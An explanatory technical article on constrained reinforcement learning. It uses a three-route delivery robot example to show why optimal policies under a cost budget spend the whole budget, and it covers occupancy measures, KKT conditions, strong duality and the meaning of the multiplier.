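# Why optimal constrained policies spend the entire cost budget

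## Rewards, costs and budgets in a constrained decision problem

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to do a task well while limiting some harmful or expensive aspect of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent is a program that acts in an environment step by step, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns by trial and error to collect more of it. The constrained version adds a second number at each step, called a cost, and a limit on how much cost the agent may incur on average. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, a robot earns reward for moving towards a goal and incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which it touches something it should avoid.

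When the policy with the highest reward would exceed the cost budget, the best permitted policy uses the entire budget. This leaves no margin for error, so even a slight underestimate of the cost can lead to a violation.

### The problem in symbols

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of each next state s′. It also has a distribution μ₀ over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), a cost function c(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a limit d. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Running a policy from the start produces two expected totals:

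J_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

J_c(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The symbol E stands for the average over all the randomness in the policy and the environment. The limit d is the budget, and a policy is feasible if its J_c is at most d. The problem is then:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both state the problem in this form. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety Gym, instead sums reward and cost over fixed-length episodes without discounting. A CMDP may also have several costs, each with its own budget.

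The discount factor affects what a budget means. With γ = 0.99, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a J_c of 100, so a budget of 25 lets it incur that cost for a quarter of its discounted time. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recommend on-or-off costs like this one because the designer can set the budget as a frequency, such as "on forbidden ground at most 1% of the time". With other cost functions, a sensible d is harder to guess. Roy and colleagues mention one group that first had to train an unconstrained agent to learn what range of costs to expect.

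### A robot with three routes

For example, a delivery robot picks one of three routes on each trip. The reward might reflect speed, and the cost might be the minutes the robot spends on a crowded pavement.

| Route | Reward per trip | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 6 |

The robot may randomise. If it takes A on half its trips and C on the other half, its J_r is 7 and its J_c is 3. The operator sets a budget d on the average cost per trip.

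### Why designers keep cost out of the reward

An operator who can accept an average cost of 3 cannot specify that limit by subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and training an ordinary agent on the difference. With a weight of 1 on the cost, routes A, B and C score 4, 6 and 4, and the robot always takes B. With a weight of 0.4, they score 4, 7.2 and 7.6, and it always takes C. With a weight of 3, it always takes A. As the weight rises, the average cost drops from 6 to 2 to 0. Values in between are possible only at the two weights where a pair of routes tie, and there every mixture of the pair has the same score, so the agent has no reason to prefer one mixture to another.

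Ray and colleagues argue that no formula a designer could check before training turns a safety requirement into the correct weight on cost. Too small a weight produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the agent from learning anything. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. A budget marks that point, whereas a weight keeps rewarding the agent for cutting cost below it.

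Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to find suitable penalty weights in practice. They trained agents to navigate to a goal under up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, every weight produced agents that met it, and many of them also navigated well. With lava added, 2 of the 49 combinations gave an agent that met both requirements and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. The grid was coarse, and they concede that expert knowledge or a cleverer search would help, but each new requirement multiplies the size of such a grid by seven.

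The same trouble appears outside reinforcement learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried twenty fixed weights across six orders of magnitude. The fourteen smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer sweep might well have found a weight that worked. They also ran a method that adjusts the weight, called the multiplier (λ), during training according to how far the average is from its target. This method hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid, with 84% accuracy, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest.

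Their other argument concerns accountability and may matter more to anyone auditing a system. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes a requirement just as surely as raising a budget from 2 to 3, but it is harder to notice because it can pass for routine tuning.

A budget is not always the right tool. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits a soft preference, or a quantity with no natural threshold. A deeper objection to constrained learning is that somebody still has to write the cost function and may write it badly, so the method only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from one function to another. Ray and colleagues answer that people can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions. They also conjecture that a cost for striking a human carries over between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular widget. The objection still holds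 in part, because a learned cost function can also be wrong.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The robot faces one decision per trip. In a general CMDP an action also changes which states the agent meets later, so J_r and J_c depend on the policy's probabilities in a tangled, non-linear way. A change of variables removes the tangle. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair:

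ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Once the shares are known, the expected totals are plain weighted sums:

J_r = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)  and  J_c = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Reward and cost are both linear in ρ, the share of time the agent spends in each state-action pair. Shifting a hundredth of the agent's time from one given pair to another therefore changes the reward by a fixed amount, however its time was divided before. The same is true of the cost.

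The set of achievable occupancy measures is also convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. Suppose a coin toss before the first step decides which of two policies to follow throughout. The resulting time shares are the average of the two policies' shares, and an ordinary policy can reproduce them without the coin toss. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to construct this policy. In state s, it chooses action a with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total share of time in s. With finitely many states and actions, the set is a polytope, a flat-sided solid with a finite number of corners.

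Linear totals over a flat-sided set make a linear program, the best-understood kind of optimisation problem. Its unknowns are the shares ρ(s, a):

maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d,

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′) for every state s, where the right-hand sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′),

and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

The second condition requires the time spent in a state to equal the time that comes from starting there plus the time that comes from transitions into it, whether from other states or from the state itself. Bai and colleagues credit the equivalence between this program and the original problem to Altman's 1999 book. Borkar, in *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, describes the general approach as recasting a dynamic problem as a static one over a convex set of measures. A standard solver can solve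 the program if P is known. In most applications P is unknown, so the agent has to learn from experience.

Without convexity, there may be no fixed penalty weight that recovers the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The answer is the point where sin x equals ε, but every weighted sum of the two functions has its minimum at an end of the interval, where the solution either breaks the limit or leaves all of it unused. This happens because the trade-off curve is a quarter circle that bulges away from the point where both functions are zero. A CMDP with every randomised policy available cannot have a frontier of that shape, because its achievable set is convex. At worst, the right fixed weight leaves the optimal policy tied with others, as on the robot's routes. This guarantee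 does not extend to a neural network that can represent only some policies.

An optimal policy for a constrained decision problem may need to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary problem always has an optimal policy that picks one definite action in each state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a 1996 article, proves that a feasible problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a non-random one. With a single budget, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, and only between two actions.

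For the robot the whole apparatus shrinks to three numbers. There is one state and one decision, so the occupancy measure is just the probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C of the routes, and no discounting is needed. The linear program is:

maximise 4p_A + 8p_B + 10p_C

subject to 2p_B + 6p_C ≤ d, p_A + p_B + p_C = 1, and no probability below zero

On a graph with average cost on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical axis, route A is at (0, 4), B at (2, 8) and C at (6, 10). The randomised policies fill the triangle between these points. Its upper edge is the reward-cost frontier, the most reward available at each level of cost. The frontier rises by 2 units of reward per unit of cost from A to B, but by only half a unit from B to C. The lower edge is the straight line from A to C and consists of the policies that never use B. A mixture of A and C with an average cost of 2 has an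 average reward of 6, whereas B has a reward of 8 at the same cost. No policy can cost more than 6, so the triangle ends at C. The budget is a vertical line, and the feasible policies are the part of the triangle on or to the left of it.

### Slack, active constraints and binding constraints

The slack of a policy is the unspent part of its budget, d − J_c(π). With a budget of 3, always taking route B leaves a slack of 1. A policy with negative slack is infeasible.

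A constraint is active when it holds with equality, meaning the slack is zero. Hazewinkel's *Active constraint*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, defines the term this way for the solution of an optimisation problem, and the definition extends naturally to any policy. Zero slack alone does not indicate how good a policy is. Under a budget of 3, the robot that splits its trips evenly between A and C spends the budget exactly and earns 7, while the robot that always takes B spends less and earns 8.

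A constraint is binding when its removal would allow more reward. Many texts have long treated "active" and "binding" as synonyms. *On Trivial and Binding Constraints in Programming Problems*, published in *Management Science* in 1962, defines a binding constraint as one that the solution meets with equality, and notes that a constraint can be binding in that sense even if deleting it would not admit a single new point. Suppose the robot's budget is exactly 6 and it always takes C. The slack is zero, so the constraint is active. But every possible policy costs 6 or less, so deleting the constraint would change nothing. An operator who confuses the two terms may see the cost at the limit and wrongly conclude that a larger budget would allow more reward.

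### The true cost and the estimate

The discussion so far has used the true expected cost, J_c(π), which is the average cost the policy would incur in the real environment. The learner has only an estimate, Ĵ_c(π), so an algorithm can enforce only Ĵ_c(π) ≤ d, while feasibility requires J_c(π) ≤ d.

The gap between estimated and true cost can have several sources. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its problem under the environment's true dynamics, which the learner does not know, so any cost predicted from a learned model inherits the model's errors. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), the cost function is also unknown, and the learner uses an inferred version that is supposed to be equivalent to the real constraint. Even when the cost function is known, the learner has to estimate a policy's cost by averaging over a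 finite number of episodes or by using a cost critic, a learned function that predicts future cost.

In the robot example, suppose a sensor misses some of the crowded stretches on route C. The route's cost in the table is still 6, but the learner estimates a lower cost and plans with that estimate. The slack it computes, d − Ĵ_c(π), can then be zero or positive even though the true slack, d − J_c(π), is negative.

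## Testing whether the best policy will use the whole budget

Before any constrained training, an operator can check whether the best permitted policy will spend the entire budget d by ignoring the constraint and finding the policies with the highest reward. If all of them cost more than d, and at least one feasible policy exists, then every optimal policy of the constrained problem costs exactly d. Fan and colleagues prove this for problems with finitely many states and actions where the agent may use any stationary policy, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

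For the delivery robot, C is the only route with the top reward of 10, and it costs 6. The cheapest route costs 0. The best policy therefore spends the whole budget whenever the budget is at least 0 but less than 6. With a budget of 6 or more, the robot takes C on every trip, and a larger budget would not increase its reward.

The test has to cover every reward-maximising policy because policies can tie. Suppose a new route E also has a reward of 10 but costs only 3. Ordinary reinforcement learning may well return C, whose cost of 6 exceeds a budget of 4, and an operator who checks only C will expect the best policy to use the whole budget. But E is feasible, no policy has a higher reward, and it leaves a slack of 1. The test should therefore compare the budget with the lowest cost among the reward-maximising policies. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara,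 Laroche and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimal policy as one with the highest reward that the budget allows and, among ties, the lowest cost.

If the transition probabilities are known, three ordinary unconstrained problems settle the question:

1. Minimise cost alone. If the result is above d, no policy is feasible.
2. Maximise reward alone, and note which actions are optimal in each state.
3. Minimise cost again, allowing only those actions. The result is the cost of the cheapest reward-maximising policy.

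If the probabilities are unknown, the operator can train an unconstrained agent with a penalty on cost just large enough to break ties. With a penalty of 0.01 per unit of cost, C scores 9.94 and E scores 9.97. The answer is only approximate, because a trained agent may fall short of the highest reward.

### The mixing proof

The proof constructs a better policy from any feasible policy with slack. Let π be a feasible policy with J_c(π) < d, and let π_r be a policy that maximises reward without the cost constraint. By assumption, J_c(π_r) > d. The policy π_r also earns strictly more reward than π, because otherwise π would be a feasible reward-maximiser, which the assumption rules out.

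Now toss a biased coin before the first step, and follow π_r throughout with probability w and π throughout with probability 1 − w. Expected totals are linear in the occupancy measure, so the mixture has:

J_r = (1 − w) J_r(π) + w J_r(π_r)

J_c = (1 − w) J_c(π) + w J_c(π_r)

The reward exceeds J_r(π) as soon as w is above zero. The cost rises as well, but it stays within the budget as long as:

w ≤ (d − J_c(π)) / (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π))

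The numerator of this fraction is the slack of π, and the denominator is the difference in cost between the two policies. Both are positive, so some positive w always works, and π cannot have been optimal. Since this holds for any feasible policy with slack, an optimal policy has none. The appendix of Fan and colleagues' paper is the better place to check the original proof, because the version in the main text has a cost term where a reward term belongs.

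Suppose the budget is 4 and the robot always takes route B, which costs 2. It could take route C, which costs 6, on at most (4 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1/2 of its trips. Splitting its trips evenly between B and C raises the reward from 8 to 9 and the cost from 2 to 4.

If we start from route A instead, the largest weight we can put on C is 4/6. That mixture also costs exactly 4, but its reward is only 8, so mixing with the unconstrained optimum does not always give the best policy.

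Carrara and colleagues give a procedure that finds the best mixture when the agent has one decision to make. It discards every option that costs more than the lowest-cost reward-maximiser, then keeps only the options on the upper edge of the reward-cost graph. From these it picks the two neighbours whose costs lie on either side of the budget. If the lower cost is q₁, the higher cost is q₂ and the budget is d, the higher-cost option gets weight (d − q₁)/(q₂ − q₁). For a budget of 4, the neighbours are B and C, and each gets one half. For a budget of 1, they are A and B, and the even mixture earns 6, whereas mixing A with C at the same cost earns 5. In problems with more than one decision, they apply the procedure in every state, using learned estimates of future reward and cost.

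*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) defines a mixture in this sense as drawing one policy at the first step and following it from then on. This is different from averaging the policies' action probabilities.

Choosing randomly between two policies once, at the start, can give a different result from choosing randomly between their actions at every step. In a small example, a door opens after two pushes, and an agent that waits at either point loses its chance. One policy always pushes and the other always waits. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the door opens half the time. If it instead pushes with probability one half at each step, the door opens only a quarter of the time. The stationary policy that matches the coin toss pushes with probability one half at first and always pushes once the door is half open.

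### The highest-cost shortcut

The test should use the most rewarding policy, not the most expensive one. If even the most expensive policy fits the budget, the budget cannot matter. But if it exceeds the budget, the budget may still not matter, because the most rewarding policy may cost less and fit. Xiao, Lv and colleagues (2019) assume otherwise in *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing*. They studied how the payment platform Alipay should send users coupons of different values over several days so that people use as many as possible within a total budget. Their highest-cost policy takes the costliest action in every state, and their lowest-cost policy takes the cheapest. If the first exceeds the budget and the second stays below it, they call it obvious that the optimal multiplier is positive.

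Adding one more route refutes it. Route D is a slow detour through a market, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 9, and the budget is 7. D exceeds the budget and A stays below it, so both conditions hold. But C still has the highest reward of any route, and its cost of 6 leaves 1 unit of the budget unspent, so removing the budget would not increase the robot's reward.

The multiplier in this example is zero, consistent with complementary slackness, the rule that the multiplier is zero when some of the budget is unspent. Xiao and colleagues choose the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes the best achievable value of J_r − λ(J_c − d). Route C alone achieves 10 + λ, so the minimum is at λ = 0. The mistake can also affect their algorithm, which searches for a multiplier whose policy costs slightly less than the budget, within a set tolerance. Here no multiplier produces a cost above 6, so the search fails for any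 tolerance below 1.

Their definition has another weakness in sequential problems, because the action with the highest immediate cost may not lead to the highest total cost. Suppose an agent has three options: a cost of 0 that ends the episode, a cost of 2 that ends the episode, and a cost of 1 followed by an unavoidable cost of 9. The "highest-cost" policy picks the second option and spends 2. With a budget of 5, an operator would conclude that no policy can overspend. But the third option costs 10 in total, and if it also has the highest reward, the constraint is binding.

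The shortcut nearly works if we assume that reward rises with cost. In *Cost-Effective Incentive Allocation via Structured Counterfactual Inference*, Lopez, Li and colleagues (2019) assume that a larger discount never lowers any given customer's expected response. They point out that always giving the largest discount then maximises reward when there is no budget. The highest-cost policy is therefore one of the policies that maximise reward, so its cost is at least relevant to whether the best policy will use the whole budget.

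It may still tie with other policies, because "never lowers" allows equal rewards. If route D had a reward of 10 instead of 1, the routes would satisfy the assumption, but D would still exceed the budget of 7, and C would still be optimal while leaving part of the budget unspent. The repair therefore needs a strict version of the assumption, in which the highest-cost option earns more than every lower-cost one. Lopez and colleagues also treat each customer as a separate decision. In a campaign over several days, the assumption has to hold for totals, and a generous coupon on Monday might reduce the customer's activity on Tuesday.

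For coupons, the assumption is plausible and the shortcut probably does little harm. But *End-to-End Cost-Effective Incentive Recommendation under Budget Constraint with Uplift Modeling* (2024) notes that a learned model's predicted response need not rise with the incentive unless the designer builds in that property, as its method does. This makes the predictions consistent with the assumption but doesn't ensure that customers actually respond that way.

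The shortcut is close to useless in safety tasks. A robot that stays on a hazard incurs a cost at every step and earns little reward, so the highest-cost policy will exceed almost any sensible budget, regardless of how much cost a good policy needs to incur.

### What the proof needs

The mixing argument works only if expected totals are linear in the occupancy measure, which requires the budget to apply to an average. Suppose the operator instead forbids any single trip from costing more than 4. Then no mixture that includes C is allowed, so the robot's best policy is to take B every time, which costs 2 less than the limit.

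The argument also needs the set of achievable occupancy measures to be convex, which usually means the agent must be free to randomise. If the robot has to pick one route and keep to it, its best choice under an average budget of 4 is B, which leaves half the budget unspent even though C, the unconstrained optimum, exceeds the budget.

Csaba Szepesvári gives a two-state example in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). Each action earns a main reward and a second reward, and the second must average at least zero. Any action in the right-hand state earns 1 on both. In the left-hand state, staying put earns 0 on both, while moving right earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. Only the first step counts. If the agent starts on the left three quarters of the time, always moving gives an average second reward of −0.5, which violates the constraint. Never moving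 satisfies it but gives an average main reward of only 0.25. The best policy moves with probability one third. Its average main reward is 0.5, twice that of the best non-random policy, and its average second reward is exactly zero.

Szepesvári also takes seriously the objection that randomised policies raise problems of accountability and explanation, for example when a dice roll decides what a website shows each customer or what an autonomous car does. But forbidding randomness makes the computation harder. He proves that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. If randomised policies are allowed and there is a common discount factor, the same check is a linear program.

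The amount of randomness can at least be small. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* describes optimal policies in which the number of constraints limits how much the agent randomises along any one trajectory, whereas a randomised stationary policy may have to randomise repeatedly. If the agent makes its only random choice at the start, the operator can log it. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) obtains an optimal policy of this form for a sensor problem with limits on long-run frequencies.

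Sometimes the environment supplies the randomness. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (2025) proves that deterministic stationary policies achieve everything that randomised ones can in atomless models, in which no single state has a positive probability. A continuous observation can replace the coin. If the robot reads a thermometer to many decimal places, it can take C when the last few digits fall in the lower half of their range and B otherwise. The proof that the best policy uses the whole budget requires convexity, and randomising is the usual way to get it.

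Guo and Song (2011), in *Discounted Continuous-Time Constrained Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces*, prove that with N constraints, some optimal policy is a mixture of at most N + 1 deterministic stationary policies. One budget therefore requires at most two policies, and two budgets require at most three. They add that the result also holds in discrete time.

Each corner of the polytope of occupancy measures belongs to a deterministic policy. A budget constraint cuts the polytope and creates new corners where the cut crosses an edge, so each new corner is a mixture of the two original corners at the ends of that edge. A second constraint can create a corner in the interior of a two-dimensional face, which may require a mixture of three original corners.

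Matching an arbitrary policy can take one more deterministic policy than matching an optimal one. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) prove in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* that, for a class of processes that eventually stop producing reward or cost, a mix of k + 1 deterministic stationary policies can match any policy on k totals. With one reward and one cost, three policies are enough. The robot needs all three routes to average a reward of 7 at a cost of 2, which is a point inside the triangle on the reward-cost graph. It takes A on a third of its trips, B on half and C on a sixth. Two routes are enough for the optimum because it lies on the triangle's upper edge.

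In a standard CMDP, restricting the theorem to stationary policies does not lower the best achievable value, because for any policy that uses memory of past events, some stationary policy has the same expected totals. Such a stationary policy may not exist when limits apply to parts of the process. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example in which every feasible stationary policy has a value of zero, while a policy with memory meets all the constraints and has a value of γ/2. A test over stationary policies may therefore miss the true optimum when a task has separate limits for separate phases.

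### Policies from a neural network

A neural network usually represents only some of the possible policies, and averaging two sets of network weights does not average the occupancy measures of their policies. Fan and colleagues extend their theorem to this case. Their main condition is that the best feasible policy in the network's class achieves as much reward as the best feasible stationary policy of any kind. Every best feasible policy in the class is then optimal for the original problem, so it costs exactly d.

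The conclusion can fail when the policy class is too limited. For example, a network that cannot put more than 10% probability on route C can spend at most 2.4, by taking B on the other 90% of trips. With a budget of 4, the test on all stationary policies correctly predicts that the true optimum spends 4, but the network's best policy earns 8.2 and leaves a slack of 1.6.

Fan and colleagues also note that reward and cost are generally not concave functions of the network's weights, so training can settle on a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The theorem does not determine how much of the budget such a policy uses. They expect the global result to carry over only for policy classes that can represent optimal or nearly optimal policies, such as a table of softmax probabilities for each state.

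Softmax, the standard way to turn a network's outputs into probabilities, gives every action a probability above zero. The robot's best policy at a budget of 4 never takes route A, so a softmax policy can approach it but never equal it. Strictly speaking, the condition for the extension fails because no softmax policy attains the best reward.

The mixing argument still bounds the slack of a nearly optimal policy. Suppose a feasible policy π earns ε less than the constrained optimum. Mixing in π_r until the budget runs out cannot raise the reward by more than ε, and therefore:

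slack ≤ ε × (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π)) / (J_r(π_r) − J_r(π))

At a budget of 4, a robot with a reward of 8.9 and a cost of 3.8 falls 0.1 short of the optimal reward. The bound on its slack is 0.1 × 2.2/1.1 = 0.2, which equals its actual slack, 4 − 3.8.

A trained agent may leave part of the budget unspent when extra cost adds very little reward. Suppose route E has a reward of 9.99 and a cost of 3. C is now the only reward-maximiser, so at a budget of 4 the theorem applies and the exact optimum spends all 4, by taking C on a third of trips and E on the rest. This earns only about 0.003 more reward than always taking E, a difference too small for an ordinary training run to detect reliably, and an agent that settles on E leaves a quarter of the budget unspent. An operator who wants to predict what a trained agent will do should therefore check the cost of the unconstrained optimum and also compare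 its reward with that of the best policy well inside the budget.

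## Computing the multiplier and reading complementary slackness

An operator whose best policy spends the whole budget will usually want to know how much reward a slightly larger budget would add. The multiplier λ measures this as a price, in units of reward per unit of cost. It enters through the Lagrangian, which replaces the hard limit with a charge for overspending:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

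The Lagrangian subtracts λ from a policy's score for each unit over budget and adds λ for each unit of slack. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc at each step.

### The four KKT conditions

A policy π* and a multiplier λ* satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions if:

1. The policy is feasible: J_c(π*) ≤ d.
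2. The price is not negative: λ* ≥ 0.
3. The price times the slack is zero: λ* (d − J_c(π*)) = 0. This is complementary slackness.
4. The policy maximises the Lagrangian at that price: no policy π has L(π, λ*) above L(π*, λ*).

In general optimisation problems, the fourth condition is weaker and requires only that no small change improves the Lagrangian to first order. The two versions are equivalent if the agent may use any randomised policy, because the Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure and the set of occupancy measures is convex.

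William Karush proved the conditions in his unpublished 1939 master's thesis at the University of Chicago. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker found them independently and published them in *Nonlinear Programming* in 1951. *William Karush and the KKT Theorem* (Cottle, 2012) reprints a 1975 letter in which Kuhn acknowledged Karush's clear priority. *Nonlinear Programming* also interprets the multipliers as prices. It treats each constraint as the unused balance of some commodity and the Lagrangian as the combined worth of the output and the unused balances. In a CMDP, the output is the reward and the unused balance is the slack.

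Together the four conditions prove that a policy is optimal. For any feasible policy π:

J_r(π) ≤ J_r(π) + λ* (d − J_c(π)) ≤ J_r(π*) + λ* (d − J_c(π*)) = J_r(π*)

The first step adds a nonnegative number, the second uses condition 4, and the third uses condition 3. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives this argument for long-run average rewards. An auditor who has a policy and a multiplier can therefore confirm that the policy is optimal by solving one unconstrained problem.

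### Strong duality and complementary slackness

We need strong duality to show that an optimal policy has a multiplier. For λ ≥ 0, let G(λ) be the highest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. G(λ) is never below the best feasible reward, because the policies include an optimal feasible one, and its slack can't bring L below its reward. The dual problem is to find the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes G(λ). The duality gap is this minimum minus the best feasible reward, and strong duality means that the gap is zero.

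Suppose that the gap is zero and that λ* attains the minimum. Then for any optimal policy π*:

J_r(π*) = G(λ*) ≥ L(π*, λ*) = J_r(π*) + λ* (d − J_c(π*)) ≥ J_r(π*)

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so both inequalities are equalities. The second gives λ* (d − J_c(π*)) = 0, and the first shows that π* maximises the Lagrangian. *KKT Conditions, First-Order and Second-Order Optimization, and Distributed Optimization* (2021) has essentially the same derivation for general constrained problems.

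*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for CMDPs with continuous states and actions and bounded rewards. Altman's book already contained the result for finite CMDPs. The 2019 proof considers R(d), the highest reward available at budget d. Mixing optimal policies for two budgets, as in the mixing proof, gives a policy that stays within the average of the two budgets and earns the average of the two rewards, so R at the average budget is at least that high. R is therefore concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. A standard theorem then gives a zero duality gap if Slater's condition holds.

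Slater's condition requires at least one policy that costs strictly less than d. It keeps the price finite. If a policy π_s has slack s > 0, condition 4 implies J_r(π_s) + λ* s ≤ J_r(π*), and so:

λ* ≤ (J_r(π*) − J_r(π_s)) / s

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses this bound with values scaled between 0 and 1, which gives λ* ≤ 1/s. For the delivery robot with a budget of 4, the best reward is 9. Route A has a reward of 4 and a slack of 4, so λ* is at most 1.25. Route B has a reward of 8 and a slack of 2, which lowers the bound to 0.5, the exact value of λ*.

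With a budget of 0, no route costs strictly less than the budget, so Slater's condition fails. The robot must take A, and every λ of 2 or more is a valid multiplier. A finite CMDP is a linear program, so a multiplier still exists here, but there is no largest one. With continuous actions, a multiplier may not exist. Suppose an agent picks a speed a between 0 and 1, with reward a and cost a². Its best reward is √d for budgets d up to 1, and the slope of √d is infinite at d = 0. The best reward there is 0, but G(λ) equals 1/(4λ) for every λ above one half, which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. The duality gap is therefore zero, but no finite multiplier satisfies the KKT conditions. Kuhn and Tucker rule out such points with an extra assumption, which they call the constraint qualification.

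If strong duality fails, complementary slackness can fail too. When the robot must keep to one route under an average budget of 4, its best choice is B, which gives a reward of 8 and leaves a slack of 2. The minimum of G is still 9, at λ = 0.5, so the duality gap is 1. The product of λ and the slack is also 1, so the multiplier is positive even though some of the budget is unspent.

A similar problem arises when a policy must meet its limit under every transition model in some range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, and the gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single model.

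### Which inferences are valid

When strong duality holds, complementary slackness implies that if the multiplier is positive, every optimal policy costs exactly d. So if some optimal policy costs less than d, the multiplier is zero.

A cost of exactly d does not imply a positive multiplier, because the multiplier and the slack can both be zero. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that either the multiplier is zero or the constraint is at its limit, and it is easy to miss that this "or" includes the case where both are true.

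A policy with zero slack isn't necessarily optimal, even for the penalised objective. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) studies systems that decide which measurements to acquire before making a prediction. It points out that a greedy policy, which always acquires the measurement that looks best at the moment, can use its whole budget and still score below the best policy on that objective.

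### Solving the three-route example

At price λ, the penalised scores of the robot's routes (reward minus λ times cost) are 4 for A, 8 − 2λ for B and 10 − 6λ for C. C has the highest score when λ is below 0.5, B when it is between 0.5 and 2, and A when it is above 2. Adding λd to the highest score gives G(λ):

- 10 + λ(d − 6) for λ up to 0.5
- 8 + λ(d − 2) for λ from 0.5 to 2
- 4 + λd for λ of 2 or more

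The multiplier is the λ at which G is lowest. With a budget of 4, G falls from 10 to 9 as λ rises to 0.5 and then increases again, so λ = 0.5. B and C tie at that price, so the best policy is some mixture of them. The multiplier is positive, so the mixture has to cost exactly 4, which means taking each route on half of the trips. The same steps work for the other budgets:

| Budget d | Best policy | Reward | Slack | Multiplier λ |
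|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half A, half B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 8 | 0 | any value from 0.5 to 2 |
| 4 | half B, half C | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | C | 10 | 0 | any value from 0 to 0.5 |
| 7 | C | 10 | 1 | 0 |

At a budget of 6, the constraint is active but λ = 0 is a valid multiplier. A solver may return 0.3 or 0.5 instead, even though a larger budget would not raise the reward. A positive multiplier from a solver therefore proves that the best policy spends the whole budget, but not that the constraint is binding. The constraint is binding only if zero is not a valid multiplier. Zero is valid exactly when G(0), the highest reward without any constraint, equals the best feasible reward.

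### The multiplier as the price of budget

The robot's best reward, plotted against its budget, follows the reward-cost frontier up to a budget of 6 and is flat after that. The slope is 2 up to a budget of 2, then 0.5 up to a budget of 6. On each straight stretch, the multiplier equals the slope. At each corner, every value between the slopes on the two sides is a valid multiplier.

An operator considering raising the budget needs the smallest valid multiplier in that range, and one considering cutting it needs the largest. At a budget of 2, adding one unit raises the reward by 0.5, while removing one unit lowers it by 2. A solver that returns a single number, such as 1.2, gives neither of these values.

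The price also holds only locally. For any other budget d′:

R(d′) ≤ R(d) + λ* (d′ − d)

A multiplier can therefore overstate the gain from a larger budget and understate the loss from a smaller one, but never the reverse. At a budget of 4, the multiplier of 0.5 predicts a gain of 1.5 from raising the budget to 7, but the true gain is 1. It predicts a loss of 1.5 from cutting the budget to 1, but the true loss is 3. By the same inequality, a policy that overspends by x earns at most λ*x more than the constrained optimum.

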